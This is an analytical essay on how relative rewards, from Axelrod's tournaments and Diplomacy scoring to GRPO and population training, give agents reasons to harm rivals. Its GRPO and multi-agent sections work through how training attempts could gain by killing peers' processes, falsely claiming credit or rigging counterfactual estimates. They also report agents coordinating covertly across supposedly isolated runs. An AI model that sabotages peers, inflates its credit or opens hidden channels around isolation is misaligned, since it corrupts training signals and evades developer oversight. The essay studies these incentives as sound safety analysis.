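Each tit-for-tat player finishes with 39 points and the defector with 28. But the defector comes first on head-to-head results, with two wins, while each tit-for-tat player has a draw and a loss. If all three began with Elo ratings of 1500, the defector would have about 1531 and the others about 1484.

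Counting wins also removes the reward for cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players who score 30 each get the same result, a draw, as two defectors who score 10 each.

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, ran two computer tournaments of this game around 1980 and ranked the entries by their average payoff over all matches. Tit-for-tat won both, against 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. It never defects more often than its opponent, so it cannot outscore that opponent in any single match. It either ties or finishes up to 5 points behind. Axelrod listed among its virtues that it was non-envious, meaning that it did not try to do better than the other player.

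Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a more elaborate relative of it won 31%. All of Axelrod's original top 15 cooperated in at least 80% of their moves. But the field was unusually favourable to tit-for-tat, and other entries did well when the researchers added new opponents or noise. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the conditions they tried. So scoring by total points doesn't guarantee that tit-for-tat wins, but it does allow a strategy to come first without beating any opponent head-to-head.

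*Iterated Prisoners dilemma tournament in class (2016 edition)* (2016), an organiser's account of a classroom tournament, describes a team that defected often and won its duels but ended up with a low score.

### Extortion, partners and rivals

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that are far better than constant defection at getting ahead of an opponent. These **zero-determinant** strategies let one player force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* explains that an extortionate version makes the player's own payoff rise by χ (chi) units, with χ at least 1, for each unit the other's payoff rises.

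With the payoffs used here and χ = 3, the extortioner ensures that its average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does. It can do this by choosing each move at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous round.

- After both cooperated, it cooperates with probability 11/13.
- After it alone cooperated, it cooperates with probability 1/2.
- After it alone defected, it cooperates with probability 7/26.
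- After both defected, it defects.

If the opponent always defects, both it and the extortioner soon get 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. An opponent that maximizes only its own score therefore does best to cooperate, even though this raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much as its own. An opponent that aims to match the extortioner's score will refuse to cooperate, and both will keep getting 1.

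The extortioner has excellent head-to-head results because it never does worse than its opponent over a long match, but its point totals are much less impressive. Two extortioners facing each other get 1 point each per round, while two tit-for-tat players get 3 each. Glynatsi and colleagues report that zero-determinant strategies typically do poorly in tournaments. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze examined how such strategies fare under evolution, and wrote in the title of their 2013 paper that winning is not everything.

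Christian Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and Karl Sigmund drew the underlying distinction, between partner and rival strategies, in *Partners or rivals?* (2015). A player with a **partner** strategy is willing to share the full reward of mutual cooperation, but an opponent that tries to get more than its share ends up with less. A player with a **rival** strategy never gets less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does. Constant defection and extortion are rival strategies. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) notes that most well-known strategies are one or the other.

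Tit-for-tat can be both, provided that no one makes a move by mistake. Its two defeats by the defector don't contradict this, because these definitions use average payoffs over a very long match, where a deficit of 5 points becomes negligible. Under head-to-head scoring, however, the defector gets the whole win for the same 5-point lead, whether the match lasts 10 rounds or 10,000.

Population size also matters. According to *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, large populations tend to adopt partner strategies when the reward for mutual cooperation is high enough. One would expect this if getting ahead of one opponent matters less when there are many others to keep up with.

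### The Southampton entries of 2004

Scoring a tournament by total points doesn't prevent collusion if the entrants care only about who comes first. In 2004 Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, organised an anniversary rerun of Axelrod's competition and allowed each entrant to submit several programs. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with programs that could recognise one another and collude. The programs could communicate only through the game, so each opened with a prearranged sequence of moves.

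In a later paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe their method. Each team had a leader and a number of helpers. When a helper recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match and let the leader defect. When it recognised another helper, both cooperated. It defected continually against anyone else. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

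Ignoring the few moves spent on recognition, a leader could score up to 1,000 points against a helper in a match of 200 rounds, while an outsider could score only about 200. Two ordinary players who cooperate throughout get 600 each. Compared with that baseline, the helper raises the leader's score by 400 points and lowers the outsider's by 400, which together make up the leader's 800-point advantage.

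Sources disagree on how many programs Southampton entered. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported 60. Rogers and colleagues say they entered four teams of 28, or 112 programs, which matches the count by two of their competitors. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that 112 was just over half of the 223 entries. This made them suspicious at first, but they later attributed it to coincidence. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton group, told Grossman that they had far too many programs and would have won with about 20.

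In the league without noise, Southampton's programs took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best program from outside Southampton scored 100,611, so the winner was 16% ahead. Rogers and colleagues give the lead as 13%, but that figure may refer to the league with noise.

The best outsider was a standard program called grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then never cooperates again. Slany and Kienreich think it did well because there were so many helpers. Against a player that always defects, grim trigger wastes only one move, while their own more forgiving program kept losing points trying to restore cooperation. Besides lowering everyone's scores, the helpers' attacks therefore made forgiveness a worse policy for players outside the team.

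The economist John Quiggin, commenting on Crooked Timber's *Iterated PD* (2004), observed that the claim that Southampton won depended on a tournament-style payoff, since the team's average score was apparently low. Grossman likewise found the team's helper programs at the bottom of the table. If Kendall had ranked entrants by the average score of all their programs, sacrificing most of them to promote a few would have been a poor plan.

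Quiggin's point is weaker when there is noise. Rogers and colleagues simulated tournaments in which one move in ten came out wrong. Under these conditions, two tit-for-tat players fall into long exchanges of retaliation, while team members can keep cooperating because they already know whom they face. With one leader and four helpers among 18 ordinary strategies, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round, the helpers about 2.29, and the best outsider 2.22. That outsider had averaged 2.35 when the leader had only one helper. So the team's average was higher than any outsider's, but part of its lead came from lowering outsiders' scores.

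Changing the competition format didn't solve the problem either. One proposal was to run repeated tournaments and remove the worst performers, which would eliminate helpers that sacrificed their own scores. Rogers and colleagues tested this with noise and a team of three. A member of the team won 86% of ordinary tournaments. When the researchers removed the entrant with the lowest cumulative score after each tournament, the team won every time, because its helpers were not at the bottom. Removing the lowest scorer in the latest tournament cut the team's wins to 49%, but partly because it made the results more random.

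Such teams are also hard to detect. Slany and Kienreich prove that no general method can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. They had entered colluding teams themselves, including a pair of programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. They also submitted more than 10,000 clones of another helper, but the organisers admitted only one. In the 2005 competition, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. More entrants then submitted teams, and programs from different teams took three of the top four places in the league without noise.

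Only the people who entered the helpers had a rank objective, since the helpers themselves were designed to finish low. An owner with many agents doesn't need contracts like those Hughes and colleagues tested, because it can write the alliance into the agents' code. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) applies this idea to research on agents that learn to collude, by giving the winner of a prisoner's dilemma tournament the combined payoff of all the players.

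### Diplomacy under three scoring rules

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and fight over 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw, and organisers have several ways to divide the credit. Under draw-size scoring, all survivors get equal shares. Under sum-of-squares scoring, which Meta's researchers have used for their Diplomacy agents, each player's share is proportional to the square of its number of centres. A French system called C-Diplo gives 38 points for first place, 14 for second and 7 for third, plus 1 for each centre and 1 for taking part.

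Suppose four players remain, with A on 14 centres, B on 10, C on 6 and D on 4. Each rule distributes 100 points, and B's score depends on what happens next.

| Event before the draw | B's score, draw-size | B's score, sum of squares | B's score, C-Diplo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 25 | 28.7 | 25 |
| D loses 1 centre to A and 3 to C, and is out | 33.3 | 24.6 | 25 |
| C takes 3 centres from A | 25 | 31.4 | 25 |
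| B takes 1 centre from A | 25 | 35.4 | 26 |
| B takes 3 centres from A | 25 | 49.4 | 52 |

With draw-size scoring, B should help eliminate D even though B gets none of D's centres. With sum-of-squares scoring, B should defend D, because D's centres would make B's larger rivals stronger. C-Diplo makes B indifferent to D's fate but gives B 27 points for taking three centres from A, since that puts B in first place. Even if A and B have been allies all game, those points give B a strong reason to turn on A at the end, when A has no time to retaliate.

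All three rules are relative, and the points always add up to the same total, but B has reason to oppose different players under each rule. A Diplomacy agent that protects weak players may be doing so only because its developers chose a scoring rule that squares the number of centres.

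## Comparisons that an agent can influence and comparisons that it cannot

A comparison gives an agent a reason to interfere with a rival only if the agent can affect the rival's result. A seller scored on its lead over a shop in another country has α = 1, but if it cannot affect that shop's results, h is zero in the condition α > c/h. No weight on the rival's payoff is then large enough to make harm worthwhile.

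Employers use comparisons of this kind to take luck out of pay. Suppose a warm summer adds 30 to the profit of every ice-cream shop in a chain. An owner who pays managers by profit alone rewards them for the weather. Paying each manager by profit minus the average profit of the other shops removes the 30. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that comparing workers in this way helps an employer only to the extent that the other workers' results give information about luck they all share. The formula is the same as for a seller with α = 1, but its effect on a manager's behavior depends on whether the manager can influence the other shops' profits. If one of those shops is across the road, the manager could also raise their own pay by harming its business.

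### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, makes a similar correction, with the difficulty of the question in place of the weather. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, a model wrote 64 answers to each mathematics question, and a reward model scored them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the **group baseline**, from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

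advantage = (own reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive **advantage** and less likely to write those with a negative one. PPO, an older method, uses a second model, typically of similar size, to predict the reward. Using the group baseline instead saves much of that computing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO for a later, general-purpose model.

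Suppose four attempts at a task earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage measures only an answer's value relative to its peers. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Before the division, each is proportional to the attempt's own reward minus the average of the others, which is the score of a seller that compares itself with several rivals at α = 1.

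But when the attempts run in isolation, none of them can change the others' rewards. A successful attempt may get a higher advantage because another happened to fail, but any other correct answer in its place would have gotten the same increase. These chance differences average out over many groups.

The model also has no lasting rival, because all four attempts come from it and the update changes that same model. Even if its success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the advantages in each group still average zero.

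### When the attempts share a machine

Suppose that the four attempts run on one computer and can stop one another's processes, as language-model agents have done in some experiments. One of the two attempts that would have succeeded stops the other before it finishes, so the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The attacker's reward is still 1, but its advantage rises from 1 to about 1.73.

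The same trick works in other cases too.

| Attacker's own result | Successes among the other three | Advantage if it leaves them alone | Advantage if it stops one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Success | 2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Failure | 3 | −1.73 | −1 |
| Failure | 2 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Failure | 1 | −0.58 | 0 |

These figures use the definition of standard deviation in *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models. Some software calculates it slightly differently, which would make the rise in the third row from 0.87 to 1.5. In the last row, all four attempts end with nothing, so there is no spread and no attempt gets an advantage.

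Interference is less worthwhile for an attempt that has to sacrifice some of its own chance of success. Leaving aside the division by the spread, the earlier threshold for several rivals applies. Interference is worthwhile in a group of four if the attacker gives up less than a third of the expected reward it destroys, and in a group of 64 if it gives up less than one sixty-third. A larger group would not weaken the incentive in this way if the attacker filled a disk that every attempt needs, because that would hurt all of them at once.

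The model as a whole gains nothing from this interference. If every attempt interfered with the others, fewer would succeed, but each would still have a higher advantage than if it alone had not interfered. The two sellers were in the same position. PPO's predicted baseline would not create this incentive, because stopping another attempt changes neither the interfering attempt's reward nor its baseline.

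For GRPO to reinforce interference, several things must hold:

- Attempts at the same task can reach one another, either while they run or through files that one leaves for the next.
- The model sometimes interferes during training, since training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs.
- The interference hits attempts in the same group that would otherwise have succeeded. Stopping an attempt at a different question leaves the attacker's baseline where it was.
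- The attacker doesn't lose too much of its own reward, and the developer doesn't catch and penalise it.

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer's training has reinforced interference in this way. However, agents in runs that were meant to be separate have made contact. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used filenames in an internal package manager as a hidden message board. He says at least some OpenAI models interacted with this group during training. The UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across evaluation runs through public code repositories.

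In both incidents the agents helped one another, which a group baseline gives them no reason to do. In a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful agent would lower its own advantage from 1.73 to 1 by passing its answer to one of the others. The incidents are good evidence that isolation can fail, but they don't suggest that the agents had learned to sabotage their peers.

### Tournaments between single outputs

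GRPO needs a reward for every answer, and a travel plan or a research report has no correct answer to check it against. A second language model can act as a judge and score each answer. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ArenaRL* that as a model improves, the scores for its answers bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The differences between scores are then about as small as the random variation in the judge's scoring.

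Their method has the judge compare answers in pairs instead. Eight attempts at the same request enter a knockout tournament, with the seeding set by comparing seven of them with the eighth. First place earns a reward of 1, last place earns 0, and the rewards in between are evenly spaced, so this is a rank objective. On a travel-planning benchmark, a model trained this way beat a reference answer in 41.8% of comparisons, against 16.4% for a model trained by GRPO on marks given to each answer separately. The researchers also describe two related methods, *Writing-Zero*, which compares each piece of writing with a randomly chosen one, and *Pref-GRPO*, which rewards images by how many others they beat.

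Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, also used groups of eight. A judge picked winners from small sets of answers over several rounds. On a benchmark of research reports, their best version scored 55.09 after the second pass through the training data, and the best method without a tournament scored 50.71. These scores come from single training runs, and some tournament settings scored lower than the best method without a tournament.

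The ranked outputs have little opportunity to affect one another. The attempts are complete before the judge compares them, and in *Tournament-GRPO* an attempt's tools can only search the web and read pages, so it can't delete another attempt's notes. The remaining link is the judge, which reads the candidates side by side. An answer might lower the others' standing by warning the judge that they contain fabricated sources, even if the attempt that wrote it never saw them. The *Tournament-GRPO* experiments didn't test for this. An answer can also fool a judge that marks answers separately, but only to raise its own mark.

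If the tools could edit web pages as well as read them, one attempt at a research report could mislead another by putting false figures on a page they both use.

Even when attempts are isolated and can't harm one another, ranking can favour an approach that gives users worse answers on average. Suppose seven attempts produce answers of quality 8, while the eighth takes a risky approach that gives quality 9 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky attempt finishes first 60% of the time and last 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. If ties share the rewards for their places, the other seven average a little under 0.5. Training would therefore favour the risky approach, although its average quality is only 5.4.

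Subtracting the group mean alone would count against the gamble, but also dividing by the standard deviation reverses this. When seven rewards in a group of eight are equal, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is higher and −2.65 if it is lower, however large the gap. So GRPO can also reward a small win as much as it penalises a disaster, even when the judge scores each answer separately and accurately.

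Yang and colleagues point out that a tournament reward can't show whether training is working, because it only compares each answer with other answers to the same query. They relied on separate tests for that.

### Paying agents for their share of the work

Developers can apply GRPO to teams by treating a complete team run as one attempt. *DecArena* (2026) does this, and so does the basic method in *Dr. MAS*, where every agent gets the same advantage from the run. GRPO then compares separate runs of the task, so an agent that spoils a teammate's work also lowers its own advantage.

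A common reward doesn't distinguish good work from bad. In *SRPO*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note that if one agent makes an early mistake and others repair it, the team's success can reinforce the mistake along with the repair. They give a shared advantage only to outputs that jointly produce the same step. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes another persistent problem, "lazy" agents that contribute little and rely on the rest.

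Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward agents individually. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one method, LLM-MCA, in which a language model reads the whole interaction and assesses what each agent contributed. Anderson's August 2026 warning about free-riding, false claims of credit and hidden work applies to rewards of this general kind. His example is automated research in which agents can see each other's changes to shared code. If training reinforces whichever agent seems to have contributed most, each agent has a reason to make its changes hard to follow.

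How the developer turns the judgment into a reward matters a lot. Suppose agents A and B each contribute 5 to a team result of 10, and A could ruin 3 units of B's work.

| What A does | Team result | A's judged share | Reward if paid the share alone | Reward if paid the share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 10 | 50% | 0.50 | 5 |
| Ruins 3 units of B's work | 7 | 71% | 0.71 | 5 |
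| Falsely claims 2 units of B's work | 10 | 70% | 0.70 | 7 |

If A's reward is only its share of the credit, A can increase it by sabotaging the other agents. If the reward is that share multiplied by the team's result, A gets 5 with or without the sabotage, because an accurate judge credits it with only the 5 units it produced. A can gain from false claims about its contribution under either scheme. The second scheme is therefore safer against sabotage, but it still depends on how accurately the judge can tell who did what.

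Free-riding has a different cause. If the judge can't tell the agents apart and always splits the result equally, A receives only half of anything it adds. A will then skip work when the penalty for doing it is more than half of what the work adds. Such a penalty arises, for example, if the developer penalizes agents for the length of their messages.

Anderson believes that adding another language model to watch for bad behaviour would not solve the problem, because training will favour subtler versions of the behaviour as long as it earns more reward. This seems right when the watching model misses some cases, but one that caught most false claims could remove the reward advantage of making them if the penalty was large enough.

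It isn't clear how close developers are to using such rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 selected works and systems and classified 10 as using shared rewards, 4 as using individual rewards and 15 as using a hybrid. The clearest public case of a developer training a model to direct a team was Moonshot's Kimi, which could direct up to 100 subagents in one version and 300 in the next. Public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did not show whether coordination between agents was a training target.

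### What the team would have achieved without the agent

A **difference reward** is the team's result minus what the team would have achieved without the agent, so it compares two team results rather than one agent with another. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to language models by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without an agent's current move.

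Suppose a team earns 10 and would have earned 7 without A, so A's difference reward is 3. If A ruins some of B's work and the team's result falls to 8, A's reward falls to 1. A loses exactly what the team loses, because A can't change what the team would have earned without it. A difference reward is therefore not a relative objective. A teammate's failure raises it only if that failure makes A's own contribution more valuable.

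That protection disappears if A can influence the estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose the evaluator removes A's final contribution but not the damage A did to B's work. The team's result without A then appears to be 5, so A gets 8 − 5 = 3, the same as before the sabotage. A could get more by locking a file that B would need if A were absent. If the team would then score only 2 without A but still scores 10 with it, A's reward rises from 3 to 8.

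Another proposal has a similar weakness. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value, which averages how much an agent adds to every possible group of its teammates, and claims that this prevents free-riding and inflated credit. Suppose A alone would earn 4, B alone 6, and both together 12. A adds 4 to an empty team and 6 to B, so its credit is the average, 5, and B's is 7. If A could reduce what B would earn alone to 4 without lowering the joint result, A's credit would rise to 6 and B's would fall to 6.

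Teams that communicate in text allow a more direct test of how much a contribution helped. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reset a run to just before a message, substitute another message from the same agent, and let the rest of the team finish. They score each version against the average of the alternatives, a group baseline that they relate to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's difference rewards. In a team of two agents, rankings based on four reruns per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference based on 16 reruns, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the messages' value.

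Chen and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average if the reruns are independent and the written record contains everything that affects what happens next. The second condition would fail if, for example, an agent had locked a file and the record didn't show it. If one rerun could stop another, the reruns would not be independent, and the alternatives could again gain from interfering with each other.

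## Self-play and selection within a population of agents

A training process can compare agents even if it rewards each one only for its own results. Suppose a developer rewards two selling agents, A and B, for their own earnings, and at the end of each day replaces the one that earned less with a copy of the other. If A sabotages B, A earns 9 instead of 10, so the reward discourages sabotage. But B earns only 7, so the developer replaces B with a copy of A, and selection therefore favours sabotage.

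During the day, learning pushes A towards whatever raises its reward, so A may stop sabotaging before the developer compares the two sellers. Selection matters more for what learning doesn't change, such as the value that an agent's reward function assigns to each event. If A's reward function includes a bonus for damaging the competition, learning will reinforce the sabotage and only selection can remove the bonus, though with two sellers selection would keep it.

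### How harm spreads in a finite population

The economist Mark Schaffer showed in 1988 that evolution in a finite population can favour traits that lower their bearers' own payoffs. Suppose one of N agents has a trait that costs it c and takes h from one rival, picked at random. The other N − 1 agents then lose an average of h/(N − 1) each, so the bearer ends up ahead of them if

h/(N − 1) > c

If the process copies whichever agents are ahead, the trait spreads. An agent rewarded with its own payoff minus its rivals' average payoff (α = 1) gains from harming them under the same condition, but in the copying process no agent's reward includes a comparison.

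The advantage stays the same as the trait becomes common. If k agents have it, each of them loses an average of c + (k − 1)h/(N − 1), while each agent without it loses an average of kh/(N − 1). The difference is still h/(N − 1) − c. The table gives average earnings for three sellers that start with 10 each and can spend 1 to destroy 3 of one rival's earnings.

| Saboteurs among the three | A saboteur earns | A seller that refrains earns |
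|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | – |

The saboteurs are always half a point ahead, so selection keeps copying them until every seller earns 6.

In a population of 30, the same sabotage lowers the rivals' average by only about 0.1, so a saboteur that gives up 1 falls behind and the trait dies out. But if an agent gives up c to make every rival lose h, the trait spreads whenever h exceeds c, whatever the size of the population. For example, if each of 30 agents can give up 0.1 to make every other agent lose 0.2, the trait spreads, and once all 30 have it, each has lost 5.9.

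Ordinary business can have this effect without sabotage. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the market price is 120 minus their total output. If each makes 40 units, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one raises its output to 50, the price falls to 30. That firm then earns 1,500, which is 100 less than before but 300 more than its rival, which earns 1,200.

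A process that copies the higher earner will therefore keep raising output until the price falls to the cost of production, which is zero here. This also happens with 30 firms, because they all sell at the same lower price and the firm that sells most earns most. Schaffer applied his result to firms in 1989, and the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms imitating the most profitable among them end up at this competitive price, which reduces their profits but benefits their customers.

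### Hamilton's account of spite

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that an altruistic trait spreads if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, r is how closely the recipient is related to the altruist, and c is the fitness the altruist loses. In 1970 he argued that relatedness should be measured relative to the population average, so it can be negative. A trait that harms individuals less related than average can then spread, even if it also reduces its bearer's fitness.

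Schaffer's condition follows from Hamilton's rule, rb > c. Relatedness r averages zero over the whole population, and an individual's relatedness to itself is 1, so in a population of N its relatedness to a randomly chosen other is −1/(N − 1). If an act harms the other by h, then b = −h and the rule becomes h/(N − 1) > c.

Hamilton called such behaviour spiteful because of its effect on reproduction. But an agent's harmful habits can spread this way even if the agent doesn't value anyone's loss, so it may not be spiteful in the sense used here.

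Biologists accept fewer cases of spite than of altruism. Victims may retaliate, and in a large population almost everyone is about equally unrelated, so few targets are worth harming oneself to hurt. In the clearer cases, the harm spares relatives. Some bacteria, for example, burst and release a toxin that kills other strains, but their relatives are immune to it.

Population training makes many copies of successful agents, so the ability to recognise copies could matter a great deal. Suppose k of 30 agents have this ability, and each lowers its own score by 1 to lower the score of an agent without it by 3. The agents without it then lose an average of 3k/(30 − k). If k is 1, they lose about 0.1 each, less than the saboteur does, so the trait is at a disadvantage. If k is 8, they lose about 1.09 each, more than the saboteurs do, and the trait starts to spread. A developer who saw the first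 saboteur fail could therefore be wrong to conclude that the population was too large for sabotage to succeed. The Southampton team's prisoner's dilemma programs could recognise one another, but people had programmed them to do so.

### When the winner overwrites the loser

Some developers compare agents two at a time. Suppose a developer has 30 sellers, puts two of them on the same street and replaces the lower earner with a copy of the higher earner. A saboteur that earns 9 replaces a rival that earns 7, and the other 28 sellers don't affect the comparison. Selection therefore favors sabotage whenever the rival loses more than the saboteur does (h > c), as it would in a population of two.

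This requires the developer to compare the saboteur with its victim. If the developer compares it with a randomly chosen seller, the chance of drawing the victim is 1 in 29. The saboteur's average gain is again h/29, though a selection process based only on who is ahead may not respond to an average. A large population therefore protects well against harm to single rivals only if the developer doesn't compare agents with the opponents they have just faced.

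In some matches, an agent can also win by obstructing its opponent. Selection will then favour whatever obstruction helps to win matches, however the developer picks the pairs for comparison.

### The Capture the Flag population

DeepMind combined both kinds of comparison in its population of 30 Capture the Flag agents. For each match, Jaderberg and colleagues drew one agent at random and three more likely to be of similar strength, then split the four at random into two teams of two. A player could tag an opponent, making it drop any flag it was carrying and sending it back to its base after a delay.

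DeepMind's agents learned from 13 kinds of event, each with its own value. Quake's standard scoring gives 6 points for capturing a flag, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying one, 1 for tagging any other opponent, and nothing for what the opponents achieve. The researchers instead started the agents with random values but fixed their signs, so that the value was positive for tagging an opponent and negative when an opponent captured a flag. The reward was therefore partly relative before any selection took place, and it directly encouraged interference with opponents.

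The program decided which agents should copy others by using Elo ratings to estimate how a team of two copies of one agent would do against two copies of another. The paper gives a threshold of a 70% chance of winning, but doesn't make clear which agent's chance it means. Each copied event value or training setting then had a 5% chance of increasing or decreasing by a fifth, and the agent played at least 1,000 more games before another change. Each agent trained for a total of about 450,000 games.

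The ratings came from matches against many opponents, so an agent gained little from one opponent's decline unless the program happened to compare the two. An agent also had good reason not to sabotage its teammate, even though the two were competing to stay in the population. Losing the match would lower its own rating, and the teammate was only one of the 29 agents the program might compare it with.

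The trained agents were very good at interfering with their opponents. They hit with 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for human players. But accuracy wasn't the only reason they won, since they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced it to about the human level. These results don't show whether selection made the agents more aggressive, because tagging is part of the game and they had received a reward for it from the start.

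### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, had almost the opposite arrangement, in which the reward was relative but winners did not replace losers. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the agents first learned to imitate recorded human games. They then learned by reinforcement from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with further terms that kept their play close to human strategies.

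Twelve agents learned at the same time, in three roles.

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played against themselves and against frozen copies of earlier players. They met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently than the rest.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, looking for weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played against all the frozen players, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

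From time to time, an agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which reached almost 900 players in 44 days. Zhang and colleagues report that main agents were never reset, while a main exploiter went back to its starting point every time it added a copy, and a league exploiter sometimes did. An exploiter could therefore lose everything it had learned because it had won nearly all its matches.

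Schaffer's condition doesn't apply to a league like this, because an agent's success doesn't increase the number of agents that play the same way. When a main exploiter succeeds, the main agent instead gets more practice against strategies that exploit its weakness. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's own account, compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws, and says they don't try to maximise their win rate against everyone. The exploiters were still rewarded for defeating the main agent, but DeepMind, the only principal, wanted those defeats because they made its final agent stronger.

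Vinyals and colleagues tested how much adding exploiters helped in a simplified version with one map and one race. Without exploiters, the main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. This is good evidence that adversarial training partners can improve play, but all three versions rewarded winning, so the test doesn't compare a relative reward with an absolute one.

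### Pong with nine different rewards

A few experiments changed the reward while keeping the game the same. The earliest and most systematic used Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) always gave a player −1 for missing the ball. They tested nine values, from 1 to −1, for the player's reward when the opponent missed.

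If a player's result is −1 for each ball it misses, this reward equals the weight α. At α = −1, a player loses as much from the opponent's misses as from its own, so both players do best by keeping the ball in play. The table shows six of the nine settings.

| α | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
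| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0 did not clearly make the players attack less. The best available sign of attack is the number of wall bounces, since sharply angled shots bounce off the walls. This number fell, then rose, and ended only slightly lower at α = 0 than at α = 1. The clear change came at negative values, where each player had a reason to protect the other. At α = −1, the players sometimes moved to the edge of the screen and passed the ball straight back and forth almost indefinitely.

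Under the absolute reward (α = 0), players also avoided serving, because they could only lose by playing. Play restarted only when one of them happened to make the right move at random. This may also explain the short rallies, because players that seldom serve get less practice at hitting the ball.

These averages come from ten games at each setting, apparently with one trained pair, so the smaller differences may be chance. In Pong, an agent can harm its opponent only by playing well, so the experiment doesn't test whether a relative reward makes agents accept a loss to inflict avoidable harm.

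### A penalty for the other team's success

Video-game developers have also adjusted α for practical reasons. In Ubisoft's Roller Champions, two teams of skaters compete to carry a ball through a series of checkpoints and then throw it into a goal. Extra laps make the goal worth more, but the other team may take the ball before the shot. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) rewarded each team for passing checkpoints and scoring, and penalised it when the other team received a reward. They tried penalties equal to all, half and none of the other team's reward (α = 1, 0.5 and 0).

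With the full penalty, the agents were cautious, concentrated on defence and never tried for a goal worth several points. With half the penalty, they often tried for these goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they learned to score them very quickly but took longer to learn to defend.

A penalty for conceding can make a team more careful. Suppose a team can score 2 now, or skate another lap with an even chance of scoring 6 or losing the ball and conceding 3. The lap is worth 3 on average with no penalty, 2.25 with half the penalty and 1.5 with the full penalty, so only a team with the full penalty should shoot at once. In this game, a higher α led to more obstruction but less risk-taking, which is some evidence against treating competitiveness and recklessness as the same thing. However, the evidence is mostly the developers' description of how the agents played, and they don't report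 how much this varied between training runs.

Removing the penalty meant that the two teams could collect more reward by helping each other than by competing, since neither lost reward when the other scored. Iskander and colleagues found that training agents against earlier versions of themselves helped prevent this.

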